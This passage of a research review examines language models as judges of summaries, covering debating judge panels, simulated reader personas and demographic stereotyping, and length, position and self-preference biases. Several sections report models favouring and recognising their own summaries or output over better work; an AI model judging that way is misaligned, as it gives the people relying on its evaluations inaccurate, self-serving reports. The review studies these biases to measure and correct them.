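On the essays, the average score from the pair of GPT-4o-mini judges fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the rounds of discussion, further below the human average of 3.49. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a full point apart and nearly agreed after one exchange, but on a score well below the human one. The two copies of Gemma 3 4B never came close to agreeing, and their error was almost the same as when the model judged alone. A developer therefore shouldn't take agreement at the end of a discussion as evidence that the score is right.

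A lower average would not by itself reduce the correlation. The strict judge alone ranked summaries nearly as well as the single judge. After conferring, the pair ranked them worse than either judge did separately, although averaging two judges normally helps. So the discussion also seems to have removed some of the information in their first ratings.

The lenient judge had the lowest error in the table because SummEval's human ratings are high, and generous scores are closer to them. This doesn't show that leniency is a good policy in general. The lenient judge's correlation was also lower than the single judge's.

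### How far the result extends

The open models in the study have between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is an older, inexpensive model. Stronger models might be less easily swayed in an argument. Song and colleagues also tested only one pair of roles, always with four rounds of revision and a plain average at the end.

The single judge's prompt for SummEval is also a problem, because it called the judge "strict and consistent". Song and colleagues argue that a neutral prompt would probably have improved the single judge, which makes their main result safer. That is reasonable for the comparison with the strict and lenient pair. But it weakens the finding that neutral discussion is harmless, since the neutral pair only had to match a judge that the prompt had probably made worse. On the essays, where the single judge's prompt didn't mention strictness, the neutral pair had a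 higher error than the single judge (0.733 against 0.644). Most of that difference came from one model, Gemma 3 12B.

### Dividing the criteria instead of the severity

Some of the conflict with the earlier studies may come from what they measured. Chan and colleagues reported accuracy and correlations, and Chen and colleagues reported correlations. Neither set of measures would show that a panel had become too harsh on everything.

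The roles in MAJ-EVAL also differ from strict and lenient ones because they focus on different qualities. One teacher might consider whether a question is simple enough for a young child, while another considers whether it connects the story to the real world. Both can be right, and together they cover more of what the experts rated. A strict judge and a lenient one look at the same qualities but disagree about how many points to take off. Averaging their scores helps only if the human panel's standard lies between theirs and neither judge gives way to the other.

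In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly count judges as collaborating only if they check different things or use one another's findings. Judges that independently repeat the same overall scoring task under different persona names don't qualify. Even then, the survey reports uneven gains from collaboration. In *M-MAD*, Feng, Su and colleagues split the usual criteria for evaluating translations into separate dimensions for their judges to debate.

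In *Beyond a Single Judge*, which tests judges on screenshots of user interfaces, most of the gain from replacing plain prompts with personas that confer came from giving each persona prepared answers about what it wanted from an interface, not from the discussion. One plain judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.716 with people, and averaging five differently worded plain prompts raised it to 0.789. Five personas with only a description reached 0.811, and adding the prepared answers raised this to 0.891. Adding discussion and giving some personas more weight brought it to 0.922.

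A developer can also keep the harsh role without letting it score. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) has one judge grade a text, a critic attack the grade and a defender look for faults in the criticism. The grader then reconsiders the grade. On SummEval with GPT-4o, this method reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.621, compared with 0.517 for G-Eval and 0.524 for ChatEval. DEBATE, an earlier method with a critic but no defender, reached 0.592.

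These figures suggest that an adversarial discussion can work when one judge keeps control of the score. But they don't include the error, so the grader may still have become too harsh. CourtEval's GPT-4o figures are 4.8% to 5.0% higher than DEBATE's for all four qualities and both kinds of correlation. Separate measurements rarely differ by such a constant proportion, so the result needs independent replication.

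None of these studies compares the two kinds of role directly. A study could do so by using Song and colleagues' models and summaries, but having one judge check the facts against the article and the other check whether the summary includes the main points. Running each pair with and without discussion would separate the effect of the roles from that of discussion.

### Panels of different models

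Judges can also be different models with no assigned roles. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged without seeing the others' verdicts. A program then took the majority when the verdicts were "right" or "wrong", and the average when they were scores.

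The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 alone did on three sets of factual questions. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of models was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters, with a Pearson correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4.

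The comparison with GPT-4 overstates the panel's advantage, because GPT-4 did unusually badly with this prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on that set and 0.873 on the third, where it beat the panel. A developer who knew which small model was best for a task would have gained little from adding the others, but Verga and colleagues found that the best model changed from task to task.

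A mixed panel can also limit a model's bias toward its own answers, which roles can't do. On one set of questions, each model overrated its own answers more than any other judge did, compared with people's ratings. In the Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth. Seven roles played by GPT-4 would presumably share that preference. In a panel of models from three companies, at most one member is judging its own work, and the other two can outvote it.

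Verga and colleagues didn't test summaries, and models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as the nine in Kohli's panel did. Mixing models also didn't correct for the strict role in Song and colleagues' test. Given those results, a developer who wants several opinions on a summary would do better to start by having different models score it separately, using the same neutral criteria, and to add discussion only if it brings their scores closer to human scores.

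## Using roles to stand in for real readers

A role that brings a judge closer to a panel's average ratings doesn't necessarily stand in for the people it describes. Testing whether it does requires ratings from those people, but Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, point out that most collections of rated text contain no information about the raters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks other than judging summaries, such as rating how offensive a comment is or choosing between two chatbot answers. The ways a simulated person can go wrong, and the methods for detecting them, probably carry over to summaries. The size of the errors may not, because a rater's age or race could matter more for an offensive comment than for a summary of a football match.

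### Real readers of research summaries

Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, compared language model judges with real readers of summaries. They recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who described their field, their expertise and what they would use a summary for. Each volunteer asked up to eight questions from their own work. For every question, a program found ten research abstracts, and two models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each wrote one summary with the volunteer's profile in the prompt and one without it. The volunteer compared the four summaries in pairs in a knockout tournament, and could answer that neither summary in a pair met their needs. This produced 420 comparisons.

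Two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Prometheus-7B (a small model built for judging), then scored the same summaries. The prompt gave the reader's role, field, information needs and question, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 from that person's point of view. Krippendorff's alpha (0 means chance agreement) between the judges' preferences and the readers' choices ranged from −0.179 to 0.158, depending on the model and the measure. A more elaborate method, which split each summary into single facts and asked whether the reader would need each one, had an alpha below zero with both models.

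The profiles did seem to contain useful information. When DeepSeek wrote both summaries, the odds that a reader would prefer the one written with their profile were 1.86 to 1, but the uncertainty range is 1.01 to 3.42, so the real preference could be tiny. Cachola and colleagues conclude that a lack of information about the reader isn't the main obstacle. They suspect the scoring method, which assumes that a model's guess about a reader's needs is right and that all those needs matter equally.

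The test put the judges at a disadvantage, though. If a judge gave both summaries a 4, the researchers recorded its choice as "neither", which readers chose in only 39 of the 420 comparisons. Asking the judge to pick one of the two would have avoided this. Llama had also written half of the summaries, and readers preferred DeepSeek's in 73% of the first-round pairs comparing the two models. If Llama favoured its own summaries, it would have agreed with readers less often. Both judges are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

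More importantly, the study didn't include a judge without a profile, so although the results show that these judges couldn't replace these readers, they don't show whether the profiles helped. There also seems to be no similar test for news summaries, or for readers a model made up, like DRPE's.

### How much a profile predicts

Before writing any roles, a developer could ask how much people's personal details explain their ratings. Hu and Collier used regression to estimate this for ten collections of texts whose raters had given details such as age, gender and education, and in some cases their attitudes. These details never explained more than 10.6% of the variation in ratings. They explained 2.9% for the offensiveness of Reddit comments and 1.4% for the politeness of emails.

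These shares are too small to help a judge much. In the offensiveness ratings, differences between the comments accounted for another 29.0% of the variation. A judge that already knew how offensive people in general found each comment would have 71.0% left to explain, and adding the raters' details would reduce this to 68.1%. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation, so it would shrink to

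$$\sqrt{\frac{0.681}{0.710}} = 0.98$$

of its former size, a gain of 2%.

In a 2012 survey of American voters, personal details that included political attitudes accounted for 72% of the variation in presidential votes. On questions from this survey, Hu and Collier found that adding such details to a model's prompt helped more when they better predicted people's answers. The best of the large open models captured about 81% as much of the variation as a regression fitted to the real answers. But when the details accounted for less than 10% of the variation, adding them often didn't help. On ratings of toxic comments, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the details than without.

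This suggests that the problem is often too little information in the profile, rather than the model's inability to use it. A role such as "fan of Johnny Depp" may be more informative than a list of demographic details because it names an attitude directly relevant to the story. A developer with a few hundred real ratings could run the same kind of regression to find out the most a role could add.

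### Agreeing with a person for the wrong reason

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave a model a real person's profile and two answers to a question, and asked which answer that person had chosen or given. Guessing at random would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on preferences between chatbot answers, 63.5% on opinion surveys and 59.1% on written reactions to upsetting news stories.

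Dong and colleagues also cut the profiles down to just the person's religion. On the surveys, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.8%, so the rest of the profile had added less than five percentage points. On the chatbot answers, accuracy stayed at 72.7%. They explain that one of the two answers was often plainly better, so GPT-4 could guess the person's choice without knowing much about them.

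If one summary is clear and the other is garbled, a judge playing a lawyer will agree with real lawyers, but it would also agree with everyone else. A developer can check whether the lawyer profile matters by running the judge again with no profile, or with the profile of a different kind of reader. If agreement with the real lawyers doesn't drop, the lawyer profile wasn't improving it.

Dong and colleagues next asked the models to state how certain they were, from 1 to 100, and used 80 as the cut-off for a confident answer. GPT-4's confident answers were right 90.8% of the time on the chatbot preferences and 80.4% on the surveys, compared with 70.3% and 60.2% for its other answers. But it was confident in only 12% of the chatbot cases and 16% of the survey cases. GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not predict its accuracy on the surveys, where the model was right 56.8% of the time when confident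 and 57.8% when not.

Even GPT-4's certainty didn't always depend on the profile. On the surveys, the number of confident answers fell from 480 to 10 when the profile gave only the person's religion. On the chatbot preferences, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 answers were right. In that task, GPT-4 was mostly certain about pairs with an obvious winner, where a developer least needs a simulated reader.

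People who had only the profile did about as well as GPT-4. For 300 of the survey questions, three strangers read the respondent's profile and guessed the answer. Their majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right on 62.3% of the same questions. This is further evidence that the profiles lacked the information needed to predict the answers, at least for opinion surveys.

### Two groups with the same average

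A profile can also make a judge worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by having 23 openly available models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The data contain 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. The models rated each text without a profile and then with profiles made of one or two of these attributes, such as "woman" or "Black woman".

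The researchers compared the spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities a model gave to each rating, instead of comparing averages. In one example that shows why, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that swears and hopes for the end of laws about what women can do with their bodies. In the table, the model is Llama 70B, and ratings run from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

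| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Women's ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.47 |
| Model, "man" profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Model, "woman" profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The men all gave middling ratings. Two of the women found the comment harmless, one found it very offensive and one was in between. A judge that rated the comment 2.5 would match both averages but would not reflect the disagreement among the women.

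To measure the difference between two spreads, Occhipinti and colleagues used the earth mover's distance. If each spread is a row of five piles of sand, this is the amount of sand that has to move to turn one row into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With $P_k$ for the model's total probability on the $k$ lowest ratings and $Q_k$ for the group's share of ratings there, the distance $D$ and the final score $s$ are

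$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{D}{4}$$

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and a higher score means a closer match. With the "man" profile, the model's running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1:

$$s = 1 - \frac{0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01}{4} = 0.91$$

Without a profile, the same calculation gives 0.76 for the men. For the women, it gives 0.64 without a profile and 0.67 with one. The profile therefore helped both groups here, but it helped the men much more.

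The small gain for the women is also doubtful. With the "woman" profile, the model was almost certain that the comment was harmless, as if all women shared one opinion, and gave no probability to the rating that one of the four had chosen. Its mean rating moved from 0.97 points too high to 1.30 points too low. The profile therefore made the judge worse for women when measured by the average rating, though slightly better when measured by the spread. With only four raters in each group, neither figure is much evidence about men or women in general, which is why the study averages over thousands of texts.

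### Who gains and who loses

Over all three tasks, models given no profile matched White raters better than Black raters, and raters with a college degree better than those with more or less education. They matched men and women about equally well. Part of the gap between White and Black raters came from the data, because a group with more raters per text has a wider spread of ratings, which is easier to match. When the researchers kept one rating per group for each text, the gap shrank, but all 12 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests, like nearly all models used as judges) still matched White raters better. The closer match with college-educated raters was less consistent. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 models were closest to raters who had not gone beyond high school.

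Adding a profile hardly changed these 12 models' average score, but it brought them closer to White raters and men and moved them further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest drop in score for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone it was 0.074, and the profile of a Black woman lowered the score by 0.087, which is equivalent to moving about a third of the model's probability one step further from Black women's ratings. On politeness, none of these profiles lowered the score.

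Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. They count women as a minority because models are often biased against them. The pattern has exceptions, since raters with a high school education gained and those with a graduate degree lost.

The gains for majority groups also depended on the prompt's wording. In a second version, the model gave the profile as its own in answer to an interviewer's question. The instruction-tuned models then did worse with a profile than without one for all 16 groups. The finding that profiles may do harm is therefore more reliable than the finding that they help for White raters or men.

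### Stereotypes and instruction tuning

Occhipinti and colleagues found larger and more systematic errors than a lack of information in the profiles would explain. If that were the only problem, a judge should ignore the profiles or make small random errors. The researchers measured how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average, and how far the group's profile shifted the instruction-tuned judges' ratings. A faithful judge's ratings would shift by about as much as the group's average differs. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

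| Group and task | Real difference | Change in the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as raters did overall, but telling a model judge that it was a woman made it rate comments as more offensive. Asian raters found emails less polite than average, but giving judges an Asian profile made them rate the emails as more polite. These two results are the best evidence that the models were following a stereotype.

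The result for Black raters is less clear. They found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, and the profile correctly raised the judges' ratings, but by too much. On this task, profiles that raised the judges' ratings generally moved them away from people's ratings. If a judge already rates comments as too offensive, even an accurate increase of 0.052 would move it further from Black raters' answers and lower its score. Some of the loss may therefore come from ratings that were already too high, rather than from misrepresenting Black raters.

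The same reasoning applies when a profile improves the match with people's ratings. Without a profile, the judges rated emails at 0.38 for politeness, while people rated them at 0.58. Most profiles raised the judges' ratings, which brought them closer to people's even when the profile described a group that finds emails less polite than average. A developer who sees a better match after adding a profile should check whether the judge was too harsh or too generous without it.

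Instruction tuning may cause models to follow stereotypes. Eleven of the models were available both as instruction-tuned models and as base models, which have only learned to continue text. With the base models, profiles improved the match for every group. Apart from instruction tuning, the two versions of each model have the same origin, so the comparison is good evidence that the uneven effect appears during that tuning.

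However, the improvement doesn't show that base models understand the groups any better, because they started with much worse scores and had more room to improve. They rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles happened to lower their ratings. The "Black" profile should have raised their ratings by 0.052 but raised them by only 0.005. Switching to base models is therefore not an obvious remedy, and their ratings would still be less accurate overall. Model size also had no relation to how much a model gained from a profile.

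### Learning from a person's past judgements

A developer who can reach some real readers could give the judge those readers' past judgements instead of a description of them. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgements. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and chose the first, the second or neither. The interface logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they reached each decision.

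For each annotator, the researchers set aside 60 judgements for testing and drew one, two, four or eight examples from another 40. Four models each received these examples, with or without the logs and the spoken reasons, and predicted the annotator's test judgements. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
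| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

He et al. recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, which raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Random guessing would give 33.3%. The gain of 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness came from the best of many set-ups, and the average gain across all of them was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The reasons helped most, while the logs mostly lowered accuracy, perhaps because a long pause can mean interest, confusion or a break.

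Examples can improve a judge just by showing it the task. To rule this out, the researchers replaced each annotator's examples with other people's. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness, so the models learned something about the individual.

On average, though, the method was not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. For someone who usually chose "neither", that means predicting "neither" every time. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on about a fifth of the items, the models predicted the annotator's answer only about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that a judge following the majority would get none of these cases right, but a random guess would be right a third of the time.

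Annotators who often departed from the majority were the hardest to predict overall, which makes the method less useful to a developer who wants to know about unusual readers. It is also unclear how much better any model could do, because the researchers didn't ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again later to see how often they agreed with themselves.

The spoken reasons take time to collect. Readers took slightly under a minute on average to make a judgement and about five minutes more to explain it, so eight examples would take each reader at least 45 minutes. That may be worthwhile for a small group of regular readers, such as the staff of a law firm. The developer would still have to test the method on summaries, which He and colleagues didn't do.

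### When there are no real readers to ask

Real readers are sometimes unavailable. DRPE's roles for an article about a missing woman included her family, and a newsroom would not ask grieving relatives to compare summaries. A product may also have no users yet. Dong and colleagues argue that a judge with a detailed profile is a reasonable substitute in such cases, provided the developer keeps only its confident answers. Their comparison with strangers partly supports this. If the alternative is a colleague guessing readers' preferences from the same short description, a model may predict them about as well and costs less.

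A simulation can also help plan a study with real people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, first had GPT-4o play people who edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. Another part of the system tried to learn from these edits to write better summaries. The simulated editors' behaviour stopped changing after the first few articles, so the researchers gave their human participants 10 articles instead of 20 and used fewer conditions.

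The system appeared to learn simulated editors' preferences after a single edit. In the experiment with 30 real people, one of the two learning methods brought no significant improvement. The other did, but the researchers distrust that result because the participants who tested it had mostly just deleted sentences. They conclude that, contrary to what the simulation suggested, neither method brought a real benefit.

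GPT-4o's edits were more consistent and more extreme than people's, which made its preferences easier to learn. The summaries it edited for children used simpler language and averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for those edited by people. The people often cut a few sentences and left the rest alone. A developer who tested only with simulated editors would have built a feature that didn't help real editors.

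The human experiment has its own weaknesses. Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the 64 people who finished, for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged. The participants were adults imagining what children or managers would like, so the study compares simulated editors with real editors.

If a developer can't reach any readers, a simulated reader's reasons are more useful than its vote. When a judge playing a relative of the missing woman objects that a summary dwells on the reward money, an editor can read the summary and decide whether the objection is fair, but reading it won't show whether 70% of relatives would prefer the other summary. Once some readers are available, even a small set of their ratings lets the developer test the simulation and possibly correct it statistically. Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using demographic prompts in place of recruiting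 people from the groups concerned, and their results suggest that simulated readers may be least accurate for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

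## What model judges miss or misread in summaries

A judge that agrees well with people on average can still misjudge a particular summary. Wu and colleagues give two examples from CodeRPE, their role-playing judge of code summaries. In the first, the code turns an object into text and then calls two functions, "po" and "pln". ChatGPT's summary claimed that the code "prints it followed by a newline character". The judge gave the summary 4 out of 4 for consistency, although the code it saw doesn't show what either function does.

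The summary may be right, because "pln" looks like short for "print line". But the judge couldn't check this, so it gave full marks to a guess. It was also an OpenAI model, like the one that wrote the summary, and may have made the same guess. Telling it to act as a code reviewer doesn't give it the file that defines the two functions, which a real reviewer could open.

In the second example, the code deletes a file. ChatGPT's summary said that the function tries to delete the file and its associated resources, and returns true if it succeeds and false otherwise. People found this concise and effective, but the judge gave it only 2. Wu and colleagues suspect that the judge simply scores more detailed summaries higher, but the low score may have been justified. The summary doesn't mention that the code returns false without trying to delete anything if the file is already closed. A programmer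 trying to find out why a deletion failed would want to know that. The basic form of CodeRPE asks only for a score, not a reason, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The researchers picked both examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

### Telling good summaries apart

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether ChatGPT could pick the better summarisation system in each of the 66 pairs formed by 12 SummEval systems. ChatGPT gave each summary a one-sentence reason and a score, and the researchers checked whether its scores favoured the same system as the experts' scores. Averaged over the four qualities, ChatGPT agreed with the experts on 58.5 pairs (88.6%). On the 11 pairs that the experts had rated most alike, it agreed on only seven (63.6%), the same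 number as one version of BARTScore, an older automatic score.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when two systems have nearly the same average rating, another panel of experts might have ranked them in the opposite order.

Shen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT agreed less with the experts about the better systems. For each of 12 systems, they correlated ChatGPT's scores with the experts' over 100 summaries. They then compared these correlations with the systems' average expert ratings. Kendall's tau was −0.64 for consistency and −0.61 for fluency, so agreement tended to be lower for better systems. They concluded that model judges become less reliable as summaries improve.

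Another explanation is that experts' scores vary little across a good system's summaries. If experts give nearly all of them a 5 for consistency, even a careful judge's scores will correlate poorly with theirs. Shen and colleagues point out that ROUGE showed no significant decline of this kind, but its correlations with the experts were already so low that they had little room to fall.

The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-4, which was right on 56 of the 66 pairs and 6.75 of the 11 close ones, slightly fewer than ChatGPT. The decline shrank to −0.24 for consistency but was −0.85 for relevance. ChatGPT also sometimes gave a reason that belonged to a different quality, such as lowering a summary's consistency score for repetition or its fluency score for leaving out important details.

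### Favourite scores and familiar wording

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for patterns in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored summaries, also from SummEval. When asked for ratings from 1 to 100, the models often answered 90 or 95 and hardly ever went below 60. Newer models may also cluster their scores near the top of a scale, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Ayyagari's tests on chatbot answers, although some of those answers may have deserved high scores.

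A model's score for one quality can also affect its score for the next. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate all four qualities in one response, starting with coherence. Its coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. When the model writes the consistency score, the coherence score is already in the text it is continuing. With GPT-3.5, rating coherence last instead of first lowered the Kendall correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' from 0.400 to 0.368. The researchers recommend asking for one quality at a time. This may not fully solve the problem, because the judge's overall impression of the summary could still affect every score.

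Newer models seem to keep the qualities apart better, as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 did in the tests by Haldar and colleagues.

Stureborg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 favoured predictable text. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model finds the words of a text surprising. For a text of $K$ tokens, where $P(t_k)$ is the probability the model gave to the $k$-th token,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k)\right)$$

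A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it rated 2 had 8.15. Summaries that the experts rated 5 averaged 6.36, and those they rated 2 averaged 6.80. So the experts also tended to rate predictable text higher, but much less strongly than GPT-4 did.

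GPT-4's ratings varied with the perplexity of the source article. The average perplexity was 6.51 for articles whose summaries it rated 5 for coherence and 8.32 for articles whose summaries it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the averages were nearly the same, at 7.63 and 7.67. A good summary might therefore lose points with GPT-4 because the article was about something unusual.

In another test, the researchers hid the article from GPT-3.5. Its average Kendall correlation with the experts dropped from 0.291 to 0.213, and its correlation on relevance dropped from 0.330 to 0.183. Without the article, a judge can't know whether a summary selected the right content, so the remaining agreement must come from clues in the summary. Such clues can work on SummEval if the systems that write badly also choose content badly, but they would fail on a well-written summary that leaves out the main point.

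### Length

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured three common biases in newer models. They had four openly available models summarise 200 recent science articles from *The Guardian* and had four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons.

This overstates the bias, because some of the short summaries were probably worse. The models had instructions to make each summary a tenth as long as its article, but a typical first draft by GLM-4.5-Air was only 23% of the requested length, so it had to leave out a lot.

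The remedy is to compare summaries of equal length. Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words in each draft, reported the difference from the target to the model, and requested a new version until the length was within 10% of the target. Of the 800 summaries, 796 reached that range. The longer summary then won about 57% of the comparisons, although winners were on average only about one word longer than losers.

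People also tend to prefer longer summaries, so a judge that ignored length would not necessarily match a human panel better. A developer has to decide whether extra length helps or hinders the reader.

### Position

To measure position bias, a developer shows the judge the same two summaries in both orders. If the judge picks the summary shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, the order decided the result. A judge that guessed at random would do this on half of all pairs. In Zarei and colleagues' tests with summaries of equal length, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

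The table shows how often each judge favoured each position, as a percentage of pairs.

| Judge | Article before summaries: first, both times | Article before summaries: second, both times | Article after summaries: first, both times | Article after summaries: second, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
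| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them. Since moving the article can reverse the preference, it would be wrong to say that a model simply prefers the first answer.

The usual remedy is to count only wins that hold in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did with chatbot answers, but this can leave many pairs without a winner. Zarei and colleagues also tried letting the judge answer "Equal". On its own, this made matters worse in six of the eight cases, because judges often answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

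The best results came from combining the "Equal" option with a written analysis. The judge first analysed each summary separately, then compared the two on each quality. Its verdicts changed with the order of the summaries 44% to 65% less often than when it compared the same qualities without the analysis or the "Equal" option.

That baseline was poor, however, because judging one quality at a time had made most of the judges less consistent than asking them which summary was better. Compared with that simple question, the full method reduced order-dependent verdicts from 53.2% to 18.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, but raised them from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The judge also used the same written analyses in both orders, which would make its verdicts more alike even if the analyses were wrong.

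Much of the added consistency came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it isn't clear whether people would also have found so many of the summaries equally good.

The judges had the most trouble with informativeness, meaning how much of the article's important content a summary keeps. With the full method, typically 42.7% of verdicts on informativeness changed with the order, compared with 4.0% of those on fluency.

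### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own summaries may be biased, or it may have written the better summaries. Measuring self-preference therefore requires comparing the judge's choices with those of other judges or people.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. A model saw a news article and two summaries. In one test it had to say which summary it had written, and in another which it preferred. The researchers also trained models to recognise their own work. In one series, the recognition score on a collection of BBC articles, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.63 after two training examples to 0.90 after 500, and the self-preference score rose from 0.62 to 0.90. But in another series, recognition rose from 0.36 to 0.56 while self-preference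 fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) compared each model's scores for its own summaries with the average score from other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama-3.1-70B scored its own lower. A developer who uses this measure should also check how the judge scores other models' summaries, because a judge that gives all summaries high scores would appear to favour its own.

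Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. Its summaries won 55.1% of their comparisons when it was the judge, with the article first, and 55.3% when the other three models judged. Ordinary disagreement between judges was as large as 15 points, so the test could have missed a small bias.

The strongest models still favour their own output, at least outside summarisation. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The remedy is to exclude each model's verdicts on its own summaries, since assigning the model a role is unlikely to help.

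### Human summaries against frontier models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used this remedy in a large comparison of human and model summaries. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 each wrote and judged summaries. The five datasets covered Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles on the same event, recorded academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each judge ranked one human summary and five model summaries without knowing who had written them.

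Excluding self-judgements, model judges preferred the human summary to a given model's summary 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Crowdworkers who ranked summaries from the same datasets preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model judges' results were more decisive because models apply the criteria more uniformly.

The way the figures were calculated may be enough to explain it. The human figure is an average over individual crowdworkers, but for the models the researchers first averaged four judges' rankings and then counted which summary won. If four judges each independently preferred the human summary 75% of the time, it would win about 84% of the group's decisions, with ties split evenly.

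The researchers also compared each judge's ranking of the six summaries with the crowdworkers' ranking, separately for each quality. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. The judges agreed with the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs of summaries. Five of the 15 pairs for each article include the human summary, which usually won by a clear margin, so agreement on pairs of model summaries was probably lower.

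Both the model judges and the people favoured the human summaries, mainly for being informative and faithful to the source, but people preferred some of the models' summaries on coherence. These results are better evidence than the older studies that strong judges can tell fluent writing from good content.

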